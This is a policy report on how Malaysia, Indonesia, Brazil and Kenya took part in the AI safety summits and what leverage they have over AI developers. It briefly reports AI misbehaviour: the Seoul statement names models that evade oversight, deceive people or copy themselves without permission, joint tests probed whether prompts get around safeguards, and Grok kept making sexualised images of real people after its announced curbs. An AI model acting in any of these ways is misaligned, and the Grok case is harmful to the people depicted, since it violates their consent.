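Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain jointly held the second, France hosted the third, and India hosted the fourth. The table draws on the official lists of attendees and signatories.

| Summit | Malaysia | Indonesia | Brazil | Kenya | Countries that signed, besides the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
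| Bletchley, November 2023 | Not listed | Attended and signed | Attended and signed | Attended and signed | 28 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | 27 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed | 58 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Attended and signed | Signed | 90 |

For all four states, the attendance list for Bletchley, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), matches the list of countries that backed the declaration. The participants list for Seoul, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes none of the four. It also omits the Netherlands and Nigeria, whose ministers signed, so it cannot be complete. Paris had participants from more than 100 countries, and Malaysians may well have been among them.

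At the New Delhi summit, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, spoke on a ministerial panel about international AI safety coordination and called for a "modular" framework in Southeast Asia, in which countries would share goals but start from different points, according to the news site Twentytwo13. Malaysia is not among the declaration's 92 endorsers, which include five other ASEAN members, but this probably means little because the declaration imposed no obligations.

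### How catastrophic risk dropped out of the declarations

In the declaration of the AI Safety Summit (2023) at Bletchley, governments agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed this danger to misuse and problems of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said that frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which included testing, but did not require anything of them.

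Six months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit were much more specific. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) recognised two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help someone outside government to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Ministers planned to work out thresholds, the levels at which risks would be severe without extra precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

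The statement from the Paris AI Action Summit (2025) contains no thresholds and prioritises access, open models, jobs, energy use and market concentration. In its short passage on safety, governments commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there and promised to keep working on risks to "information integrity", which mostly means false and misleading content. The United States and Britain did not sign, though neither objected solely because the statement was too weak on catastrophic risk. The United States in particular was moving away from AI safety as a diplomatic cause.

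Frontier AI risk had almost disappeared from summit declarations by the time governments met in New Delhi. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", but it uses "voluntary" ten times. In it, governments recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and noted the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration.

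| Test | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names loss of control | Yes | Yes, in more detail | No | No |
| Names mass-casualty misuse | Partly, through biotechnology and cybersecurity | Yes, through chemical and biological weapons | No | No |
| Places duties on model developers | No, only a stated responsibility | No, only a stated responsibility | No | No |
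| Creates a testing body | No, but supports a research network | No, but plans cooperation among institutes | No | No |
| Requires incident reports | No | No | No | No |

The number of signatories more than tripled between the first summit and the fourth. Agreement is harder among more signatories, which explains part of the change in wording. It cannot explain all of it, because China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration, which used the word "catastrophic".

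### Whether these states pushed for the change

The later declarations are closer to what Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya say they want. In New Delhi, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned that "when few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination", according to *Mission to India* (2026), a page from Planalto, the president's office. ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* reports that he listed hate speech, disinformation, child pornography and femicide among the harms AI can fuel. A summit about access and development suits a government that puts such present harms first.

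It is much harder to show that any of the four caused the change. The host government largely controls a summit's agenda, and the hosts were Britain, South Korea, France and India. Indonesia and Kenya signed both the most demanding text, in Seoul, and the least demanding one, in New Delhi. This suggests that they accept the host's draft and do not hold out for stronger or weaker language on severe risk. Brazil missed only the Seoul statement, and could have done so for many reasons.

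Kenya has the best claim to have shaped an outcome of the Paris summit. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists it as one of nine founding members of a platform to support AI in the public interest, along with France, Germany, India, Nigeria, Chile, Morocco, Finland and Slovenia. The platform was to support open data, model development, audits and computing power. France hosted the summit and launched the platform there, so Kenya was a founding partner in another country's project.

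India, a lower-middle-income country, did more than any of the four by hosting a summit. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked in New Delhi for transparent "glass-box" safety rules, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026), but the declaration contains none. India could choose the meeting's seven themes and get 90 countries to endorse them, but getting the United States and China to endorse a safety rule would have been harder. A middle-income country can evidently set the subject of a summit, though the subject India chose left out frontier risk.

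### Whether signing changed anything at home

Ministers at the Seoul summit recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models available in their jurisdictions. The wording covers deployment and use as well as development, so it applies to Indonesia and Kenya even though nobody trains a frontier model there. Another sentence, on outside evaluations, covers only models developed in the signatories' jurisdictions, so it has no practical effect on either country.

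Neither Kenya's AI strategy nor the regulations Indonesia is drafting follows up on the first sentence. Brazil's senators likewise left loss of control out of the bill they passed a year after the Bletchley summit. Malaysia, which signed nothing, is the only one of the four countries where a minister has warned parliament about loss of control, and the only one planning a safety institute.

Four countries are too few to prove that signing makes no difference, but they do show that a signature is a poor guide to national policy. This is probably because foreign or technology ministries send someone to the summit while other officials write the strategy at home. A Kenyan senator or an Indonesian legislator who wants a clause on frontier models could still use the Seoul text, because their governments accepted in it that they are responsible for frameworks for such models.

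### Kenya in the network of safety institutes

The plan for a network of AI safety institutes came from a small group of rich countries. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their leaders also signed the summit's main declaration, while the other countries took part only at ministerial level (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, then announced that the institutes would meet in San Francisco, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

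Kenya was one of the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when it met in San Francisco in November 2024. It was the only African member and the only one outside the high-income group. Kenya had no safety institute, so officials represented the government. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia did not join. The network had no power over developers, but its members agreed to share research, develop common ways of testing models, write guidance and help countries at different stages of development take part.

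Kenya has since taken part in at least two joint testing exercises. In the first, which Singapore led in 2025, testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili. They checked how the models handled requests involving privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime, and whether specially worded prompts could get around the safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The testers also compared an AI model's grading of the answers with human judgements and found that the AI grader's reliability varied.

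This is useful work for Kenya, whose own staff could hardly have organised an exercise on this scale. A later exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Cybersecurity is the closest either exercise came to catastrophic risk. Neither tested whether a model would resist being shut down or help someone make a pathogen.

Kenya's membership may explain why the network ran tests in Swahili, but the network might have included an African language anyway. Ministers in Seoul had already asked for tests that took account of cultural and linguistic diversity. The ten languages also included Malay, though Malaysia is not a member, presumably because Singapore is and has Malay as an official language. Without Kenyans, however, the network would have had more trouble finding people to judge the Swahili answers.

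In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", as the summit declarations had, and emphasises measuring what models can do. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had also dropped the word. Kenya had no visible part in these decisions.

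The narrower focus may be an advantage for a country with few specialists. Methods for testing a model in Swahili remain useful even if an American administration dislikes the term "AI safety", and a Kenyan regulator could use them on models that local hospitals and banks want to buy. The risk is that the network gets better at measurement but nobody decides how to respond to a bad result. No public body in Kenya is currently required to act on such a result.

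### Experts on the two scientific panels

Governments also take part by nominating experts to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. For the January 2025 edition, André de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, represented Brazil. Hammam Riza, who leads an Indonesian association for AI research and industry, represented Indonesia, and Nusu Mwamanzi of the information and communications ministry represented Kenya. Malaysia, which had not attended Bletchley, had no representative on the panel.

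Panel members advised on the report's scope and commented on drafts, but Yoshua Bengio and a team of writers decided what went into it. A seat on the panel therefore gives a country more of a chance to review the report than to write it. Some other experts from these countries were senior advisers, including Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and Jane Munga, a Kenyan researcher at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington.

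The United Nations created its own scientific panel in 2025. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. The members, including Ludermir, serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, chairs the panel with Bengio, which probably makes her the most prominent person from a middle-income country in this field.

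The panel's members have continued to address catastrophic risks from AI, a subject that diplomats dropped. In their first report they warned of "catastrophic harm", with or without malicious users, according to UN Geneva's *AI Governance*. Ressa and Bengio declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta can therefore cite a report with UN authority on the danger, but has to work out its own policy response.

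### What the four states said in Geneva

The UN General Assembly also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations (2026) describes as its platform for all governments and other interested groups to discuss cooperation on AI. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Far more countries attended than at Bletchley. The UN is also the forum Lula had called for in February, when he said no other could replace its "universality".

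Indonesia's position is the clearest of the four. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, spoke on the second day, and the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records the speech. Meutya wanted governance to go "beyond managing risk" and focus on the gap between countries. Meutya asked for access to cloud services and computing, AI in local languages, help with skills, and voluntary financing, and ended with the principle "capacity before compliance".

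The slogan makes sense for rules that Indonesian hospitals and start-ups would have to follow. Malawi's minister similarly complained in the same session that countries without the scale of rich ones still have to meet the same high standards. The slogan makes less sense for frontier models, because the companies that would have to comply are American and Chinese and do not lack capacity. Indonesia needs skilled staff to interpret a developer's test results, but the developer can run the tests before Indonesia has those staff.

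Meutya also presented Indonesia's child protection rule, which delays children's access to high-risk platforms until they are 16, and said platforms had deactivated five million accounts. ANTARA's report featured the rule prominently. It is a good example of a government promoting internationally a policy it has already put into practice, but it concerns children's use of platforms and has little bearing on the training or release of AI models.

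Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, focused on AI's environmental footprint in a panel on international standards, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2*. He also spoke at a side event where Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, called for steps towards an AI governance agency (G20 Interfaith Forum, 2026). Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia did not speak in the ministers' session on the second day. The list of speakers had begun the day before, and the chairs ran out of time before finishing it.

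Other governments went further on rules. Bahrain, a high-income country, said it was leading exploratory work towards a study for a global treaty on AI-related risks. Pakistan wanted newcomers to help write norms and standards, and Thailand offered itself as a place to test them. The American delegate, Katie Strickland, argued that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work. Because the United States took that position, a binding rule on developers had no chance in Geneva, regardless of what Indonesia or Kenya said.

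### What Geneva produced

The meeting's main result was a summary by the two co-chairs, which does not bind anyone. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives its four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
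- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring them together.

Catastrophic risk is not one of the four points, although the panel had warned about it the month before and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the Dialogue's themes. The second point matches what Indonesia asked for, but too many other governments asked for it to attribute the wording to Indonesia. The third point is also hard to attribute to Indonesia. Indonesia brought a rule on children, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a child safety pledge at the opening, and G7 leaders had adopted a declaration on the subject three weeks earlier.

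The consultations before Geneva help to explain the result. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, Tanner and colleagues report. This may be because most UN members are developing countries that lack capacity. Governments may also hope to receive training or computing power from a UN process, while a university or campaign group has less to gain from asking for it. The ranking does not show what any one of the four states wanted.

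Experts who discussed the summer's meetings with Tanner and colleagues disagreed about the one in Geneva. More than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear. Both views could be right, since governments gain little from such an opportunity until they bring a proposed text.

### The network that Kenya helped to start

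Around the UN General Assembly in 2025, Kenya and Saudi Arabia launched an initiative for countries to cooperate on AI capacity-building. Senegal's minister spoke for the group in Geneva and credited the two countries with the initiative. Zimbabwe's minister also endorsed the network by name. Its members include Brazil, China, Germany, India, Japan, Rwanda and Viet Nam. They want to exchange expertise, widen access to data and computing, support local innovation and help governments with national strategies.

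This meets the test of influence better than anything else the four states have done. The institution exists, it has members on several continents, and the evidence for Kenya's role in its origin comes from Senegal, which has no reason to exaggerate that role. Kenya is also a lower-middle-income country with no frontier developer, the kind of state that should have the least effect if the rule-taker view is right.

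The network's own effect is less certain. It relies on voluntary contributions, and many other initiatives do similar work. UN agencies told the Geneva meeting that they had mapped 623 capacity-building initiatives, of which only 87 involved more than one agency. The network has also not taken on catastrophic risk, though it easily could, because training regulators to read safety evaluations is capacity-building too. Kenya helped the safety institutes develop methods for testing in Swahili. If it asked the network's centres to share those methods, it would connect its two best positions with few extra resources.

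Brazil has a weaker claim of the same kind. In 2024 NETmundial, a Brazilian-led meeting on internet governance, produced principles for running discussions that include governments, companies and civil society. A speaker in Geneva urged governments to use them as the guide for all AI processes. The principles concern who gets to speak and how, so they could affect a future negotiation on frontier models without favouring any particular rule. The co-chairs' summary calls for wider participation, but many others wanted that too.

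Kenya and Brazil also attended the G7 meeting in France in June 2026 as partner countries. The French government had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, and the talks covered supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The meeting put the two countries closer to the people who make decisions about frontier models than they had been in Geneva. No G7 commitment on frontier risk is known to have come from either country.

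### Red lines and the pace of development

In September 2025, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the start of the General Assembly's high-level week. Its supporters asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems must never do or be used for. More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations signed at the launch, including scientists, former heads of government, Nobel laureates and campaign groups. Governments were not asked to sign the call, so the list of signatories does not show which states agreed with it.

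A red line would suit a norm entrepreneur fairly well. A ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, for example, is specific enough for others to recognise a breach, and Indonesia and Kenya accepted in Seoul that such copying could pose a severe risk. Either country could have proposed this ban in Geneva. Meutya's speech did not include a red line, and the co-chairs recorded no agreement on one.

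Calls to slow down frontier development are newer. Most came from people inside American AI companies in the second half of 2026, after the Geneva meeting, and were aimed mainly at the American government. Gobind's speech to Malaysia's parliament in October is the closest any of the four has come to a response. He described a danger that worries many who want a slower pace, but he did not ask developers to wait.

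The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, five months after the deadline in the red lines call. Its current mandate covers no sessions after that one, whereas the scientific panel has a three-year term. A government that wants the next summary to include a sentence on loss of control has until May 2027 to draft one and find co-sponsors. Malaysia's parliamentary record already contains most of the wording.

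## What leverage do they have over frontier developers?

Middle-income states can make AI companies change the service they offer locally, and Brazil has made one company change the data it trains on. None of the four countries is publicly known to have made a developer test for a catastrophic risk. Their strongest leverage is access to their own users, because no other country can supply those. Data centre sites, minerals and data workers give them less leverage, mostly because companies can find them elsewhere.

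### When a developer complies

A developer has reason to comply when compliance costs less than the loss it expects from refusing. That expected loss is the chance that the state carries out its threat, multiplied by the value the developer would then lose:

cost of compliance < chance of the threat being carried out × value at stake

In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* gives the penalty for disobeying as 50,000 reais a day, or about $3.3 million a year. Facebook had 102 million active users in Brazil, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, so the fine would have cost Meta about three cents per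 user per year.

Losing the users would have cost far more. Meta's worldwide revenue in 2023 was about $135 billion, or roughly $44 for each of Facebook's three billion monthly users. Advertisers pay less to reach Brazilians than Americans, but if Meta earned $15 a year from each Brazilian user, it would earn about $1.5 billion a year in Brazil. The table compares the fine with a year-long block. It uses Brazil's revenue per inhabitant for Malaysia, Indonesia and Kenya, which is a generous assumption.

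| Threat | Value at stake per year | Assumed chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil fines Meta | $3.3 million | 100% | $3.3 million |
| Brazil blocks Meta | $1.5 billion | 5% | $77 million |
| All four countries block Meta | $4.3 billion | 5% | $213 million |
| The same joint threat, half as believable | $4.3 billion | 2.5% | $106 million |

If Brazil alone demanded safety tests that cost $100 million a year, Meta would refuse. It would comply if all four countries demanded them together, even if it considered their joint threat only half as believable as Brazil's. The tests cost about the same whether one country or four ask for them, so Meta would weigh a single cost against the combined loss. This works only if all four want the same tests, because the costs of different tests would add up too.

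A coalition can also make a threat less believable. Four governments have to decide to carry it out instead of one, and the company can offer one of them a data centre or a training programme to stay out. In this example, the joint threat fails once the chance that it will be carried out drops below about 2.3%.

Revenue also overstates the value at stake, since a company that loses users no longer has to pay to serve them. This matters most for companies that sell only a chatbot. If one had 50 million users in Brazil and 5% of them paid $120 a year, it would earn $300 million a year there, and a 5% chance of losing that revenue to a block would be an expected loss of $15 million. Losing the 47.5 million users who don't pay might save the company money in the short run, though it would also lose future customers.

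Complying with a government's demand costs a company less if it can make the change in that country alone. A threat large enough to make a company hide a feature from users in Indonesia may be far too small to make it retrain a model. Retraining is expensive, and the company may also worry that giving in to one government will invite demands from others.

### Access to users

Malaysia and Indonesia tested this leverage on Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. Malaysia's communications regulator sent xAI and X notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards. In its replies, X relied mainly on users to report abuse. According to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026), the regulator objected that X had not addressed risks arising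 from the tool's "design and operation", an unusually direct criticism of how a company built an AI system.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. Malaysia's communications minister told parliament that the regulator had internet providers block the website and the app. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, says the three governments acted quickly partly because they had blocked pornography or gambling sites before and already had the legal powers.

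On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that X would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The second measure is an easy local fix. The timing suggests that the blocks mattered, but X faced much other pressure. California opened an investigation the same day, Britain's media regulator had opened one two days earlier, and the European Commission had sharply criticised xAI (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). California and Europe are worth much more to X than Malaysia and Indonesia, so the two blocks may only have reinforced a decision that X was already close to making.

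Both governments then restored access based on assurances from X. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X confirmed that the safeguards were in place. It said it would keep monitoring, and it had already appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings. Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February, ANTARA reports, on the condition that X improve its compliance with Indonesian law. X had described its safeguards in a letter to the minister, and the ministry said it could review the arrangement at any time.

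A regulator that cannot inspect a model can still refuse to accept a company's description of it. On 20 January, Brazil's data protection authority, federal prosecutors and consumer agency jointly recommended that X stop Grok from producing such images. On 11 February they concluded that X's measures were insufficient and that the company had not provided evidence for them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). They gave X five days to comply or face legal action and fines.

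Brazil's scepticism looks justified. Just after X announced the curbs, nine Reuters journalists in the United States and Britain tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, often after a warning that the person pictured was vulnerable or had not consented. In a second round in late January, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same requests, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The results suggest that X had mostly filtered Grok's public account and left the underlying model able to produce such images. They do not show whether the local restrictions worked in Malaysia or Indonesia, because none of the journalists was in either country. The dispute continued in late November, when The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised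 images* (2026) reported that two American attorneys general had accused Musk's businesses of avoiding safeguards when they designed Grok.

Grok was also easy to block because Malaysians could switch to several rivals. Blocking a model that hospitals, banks and ministries used every day would hurt the country that did it, and the developer would know that. A block therefore becomes less likely as a model becomes more useful, which is also when its dangers are likely to grow. A state can partly protect its leverage by making sure that important services can switch to another model.

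Brazil has shown that it will cut its own residents off from a popular service to enforce its laws. Its Supreme Court blocked X, which had some 20 million Brazilian users, from the end of August to 8 October 2024 because the company had ignored orders and had no legal representative in the country. X eventually named a representative and paid its fines. Any developer judging whether Brazil would carry out a threat has to take that episode into account.

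### Data protection law

In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy to let it train generative AI on Brazilians' public posts on its platforms. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended the change on 2 July. It found that people who had shared pictures with friends and family, sometimes years earlier, could not reasonably have expected a company to train AI on them, and that the data might reveal their religion, politics or sexuality. Users in the EU had received emails and app notifications about the change, while Brazilians had to find it on Meta's privacy page and go through eight steps to opt out.

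Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the authority refused, because the company had promised improvements without giving dates or evidence, but gave it five more working days to certify that it had stopped training. On 30 August the ANPD accepted a plan from Meta and let training resume. Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days in advance, make opting out easier for both users and non-users, and pseudonymise data before training by replacing details that identify people. The ANPD kept its ban on training with data from anyone under 18. Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024) reports that notices began going out on 3 September.

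Of all the cases, this one came closest to affecting the model itself, because the ANPD changed which data Meta could use and how it had to prepare them. The change may still have been small. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear whether Meta had already trained on Brazilian data before the order, or what would happen to those data if it had. The decision also does not specify how Meta would exclude children's posts.

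The case fits poorly with the theory that European rules spread by themselves. Meta treated Europeans better than Brazilians until a Brazilian authority objected, so it could easily vary its protections by country. Brazil had to secure the protection separately, and did so in two months by threatening a fine that Meta could easily have paid. The demand was easy to meet, and Meta had other business in Brazil that depended on good relations with the country's regulators.

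Restricting the use of personal data gives a country limited leverage, because developers can get most of the data they want from other countries. Some data, such as Brazilians' family photographs, is available only from one country, but a general-purpose model can learn Portuguese from books and websites, so losing one country's users' posts would rarely stop a company from training. Privacy law also covers only personal data, so a regulator would have no grounds to object if a model learned dangerous biology from scientific papers.

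The ANPD's reach has grown since then. In 2026 it began monitoring how ready AI applications, other apps and app stores were to meet new obligations under a decree, in preparation for later enforcement. Officials who ask dozens of companies how their safeguards work will gain experience they could use on more serious risks, even while Brazil's AI bill is stuck in Congress.

### Courts

Courts can act even when a government is unwilling to. The main test in Kenya began in 2022, when Daniel Motaung sued Meta and its contractor Sama. Motaung had screened violent and sexual material for Facebook in Nairobi and said the work damaged his mental health. About 185 other moderators later sued over the loss of their jobs and are seeking $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

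Meta argued that nobody could sue it in Kenya because it was not based there. A Kenyan labour court disagreed in April 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in September 2024. The labour court postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026, and in April it ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify. By November, no judgment on the merits had been reported, and *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) described the dispute as open.

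The ruling on jurisdiction matters more to frontier developers than the amount of money. If Meta can be sued in Kenya over the treatment of a contractor's workers, Kenyans could argue that a California developer can be sued in Kenya over serious harm its model causes in Nairobi. A judge would not have to agree, because the appeal concerned employment. Collecting damages could be even harder if the developer had few assets in Kenya.

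Another case against Meta comes closer to large-scale harm. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war of 2020–2022. One of the Ethiopians is the son of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed in November 2021 after Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan. The case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). It concerns whether a company's design of an AI system contributed to deaths, but the system ranks posts and is far from a frontier model.

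A Kenyan court has already made one technology company delete data it collected unlawfully. Worldcoin, a project of Tools for Humanity, scanned Kenyans' eyes in 2023. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company. On 5 May 2025 the High Court ruled that the project had broken data protection law, partly because it had not carried out the required impact assessment, according to the Katiba Institute's *Institute welcomes deletion of unlawful data by Worldcoin* (2026). The judge ordered it to delete the scans within seven days under official supervision. Kenya's data commissioner confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the ruling.

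The Worldcoin ruling could be a useful precedent. The company skipped an assessment that Kenyan law required before it collected data, and a court ordered it to delete the data. A law could similarly suspend sales of a model that had not undergone a required safety test. But withdrawing an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied is much harder than deleting a database.

Companies can avoid some of this exposure by moving out of Kenya. Claimants may then have to sue in California or Ireland, where lawyers cost more and judges may see less connection to the harm. A developer that offers its model only over the internet, with no Kenyan staff or contractors, already has little in Kenya that claimants could seize.

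### Data centre sites and power

The Malaysian state of Johor has land, power and fast connections to neighbouring Singapore, one of Asia's main business centres. It became one of the region's fastest-growing data centre markets after Singapore restricted new construction in 2019. In 2024 the state government set up a committee to vet data centre applications, and it rejected nearly 30% of them in the committee's first months, mainly because water and electricity were limited. Officials can evidently refuse companies that want to build in Johor, but they have done so to protect local supplies, not to obtain safety tests.

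The economist Raymond Vernon described how this kind of leverage changes over time. Before a foreign company builds a mine or factory, it can choose among countries and ask for good terms. Afterwards it cannot move what it has built, and the host government can demand more. Data centres only partly fit this pattern. The owner cannot move the building or grid connection but can move the chips, which make up much of the cost and lose value within a few years anyway.

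Using the leverage late would also deter future investors. Thailand, India, Australia, the Gulf states and Batam in Indonesia all want data centres, and most AI computing power is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's figures. Data centres near users can respond faster, but a developer can train a model almost anywhere with enough electricity. Malaysia could therefore slow a company's service in Southeast Asia more easily than it could delay a new frontier model.

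Pressure on data centres would also often reach developers only indirectly. The owner of a data centre in Johor is often a property company or a cloud provider, which rents computing to developers and may not know what they are training. Malaysia could attach conditions to new approvals. For example, it could require operators to tell the government which customers use very large amounts of computing, report serious AI incidents, and keep a way to switch machines off on official orders. Meeting these conditions would cost operators much less than moving, and less than the loss they would expect from refusing. The information Malaysia gained would cover only models that run on its soil, and not those that run elsewhere, such as in Virginia.

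### Minerals and chip packaging

Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel and is one of the largest producers of tin. Brazil supplies about 90% of the world's niobium and has large deposits of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Malaysia has one of the biggest rare-earth processing plants outside China. Kenya has deposits of niobium and rare earths but has barely begun to develop them.

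Most of these minerals have little to do with AI. Nickel goes mainly into stainless steel and batteries, and niobium into stronger steel. Tin offers the most leverage, because manufacturers use it in the solder that joins chips to circuit boards. But China, Myanmar and Peru also produce it, and a server contains only a small amount, so a shortage would hurt carmakers and phone companies long before frontier developers, who could outbid most other buyers.

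Indonesia's nickel policy shows when mineral leverage works. The government banned exports of unprocessed ore in 2020, and companies, most of them Chinese, built smelters in the country to get access to the ore. The ban hit the same industry that Indonesia wanted to act, and the companies could meet its demand by building something profitable. But a country that used its minerals to demand safety tests would need smelters, component makers, chip companies and cloud providers to pass the demand along to developers. Each of them would find it easier to look for another supplier than to lobby a developer such as OpenAI.

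Malaysia has a more direct role in making chips. By the government's count, it handles about 13% of the world's chip assembly, testing and packaging, the steps that turn a piece of silicon into a finished part. But companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and they could move much of the simpler work to the Philippines, Viet Nam and China. If Malaysia stopped shipments, workers in Penang would probably be the first to suffer. American chip controls add another risk for any state that tries to withhold shipments.

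### Data workers

AI companies hire people to label data, rate answers and screen violent material, and Kenya has become a centre for this work. When moderators in Nairobi formed a union in 2023, its members included people who had worked on OpenAI's systems. Some Kenyans had labelled descriptions of abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT, which made the product safer. Withholding data work is therefore a poor way to demand safety, because a strike could leave a model with weaker safeguards.

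Data workers are also easy to replace. Moderators say they lost their jobs at Sama for trying to organise, and could not get the same work at Majorel, which took over the Facebook contract. A developer can find English-speaking workers in Ghana, India or the Philippines, and AI systems increasingly do simple labelling. Specialists are harder to replace. A company testing how a model handles medical questions in Swahili needs people who know both medicine and Swahili, and few of them live outside East Africa.

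The workers' own leverage is mostly legal and reputational. Thirty former moderators have filed a separate suit for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, and more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability from the outsourcing industry. Such cases can make it more expensive to treat people badly, and they might also bring out testimony about how companies prepare training data and how they respond when workers report something dangerous. Kenya would benefit from a law that let workers tell a regulator about dangerous findings, such as a model giving useful instructions for a weapon, without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

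### Whether any case concerned catastrophic risk

None did. Regulators and claimants were concerned with sexual images, privacy, working conditions and hate speech, and relied on laws written for those subjects.

| Case | What the state or claimants wanted | Result | Effect on how a company trains or tests AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia, January–February 2026 | Safeguards against sexual images | Both restored access after X gave assurances | Restrictions on use; no confirmed change in training |
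| Grok in Brazil, January–February 2026 | The same, with evidence | Authorities rejected X's first measures | No confirmed change |
| Meta in Brazil, July–August 2024 | An end to training on users' data | Training resumed with notices, an opt-out and no data from minors | Changed the training data |
| Meta's moderators in Kenya, since 2022 | Compensation and better treatment | Courts accepted the case; no reported judgment on the merits | None |
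| Worldcoin in Kenya, 2025–2026 | Deletion of eye scans | The regulator confirmed deletion | None |

Brazil's electoral courts have come closest to making a risk assessment compulsory. Their rules for the 2026 campaign required platforms to assess how they might affect the integrity of the election, and in August X filed a compliance plan covering the social network and Grok. A developer therefore had to explain to a Brazilian authority, in writing and before the vote, how its product might affect the election and how it would respond. Brazil could ask similar questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

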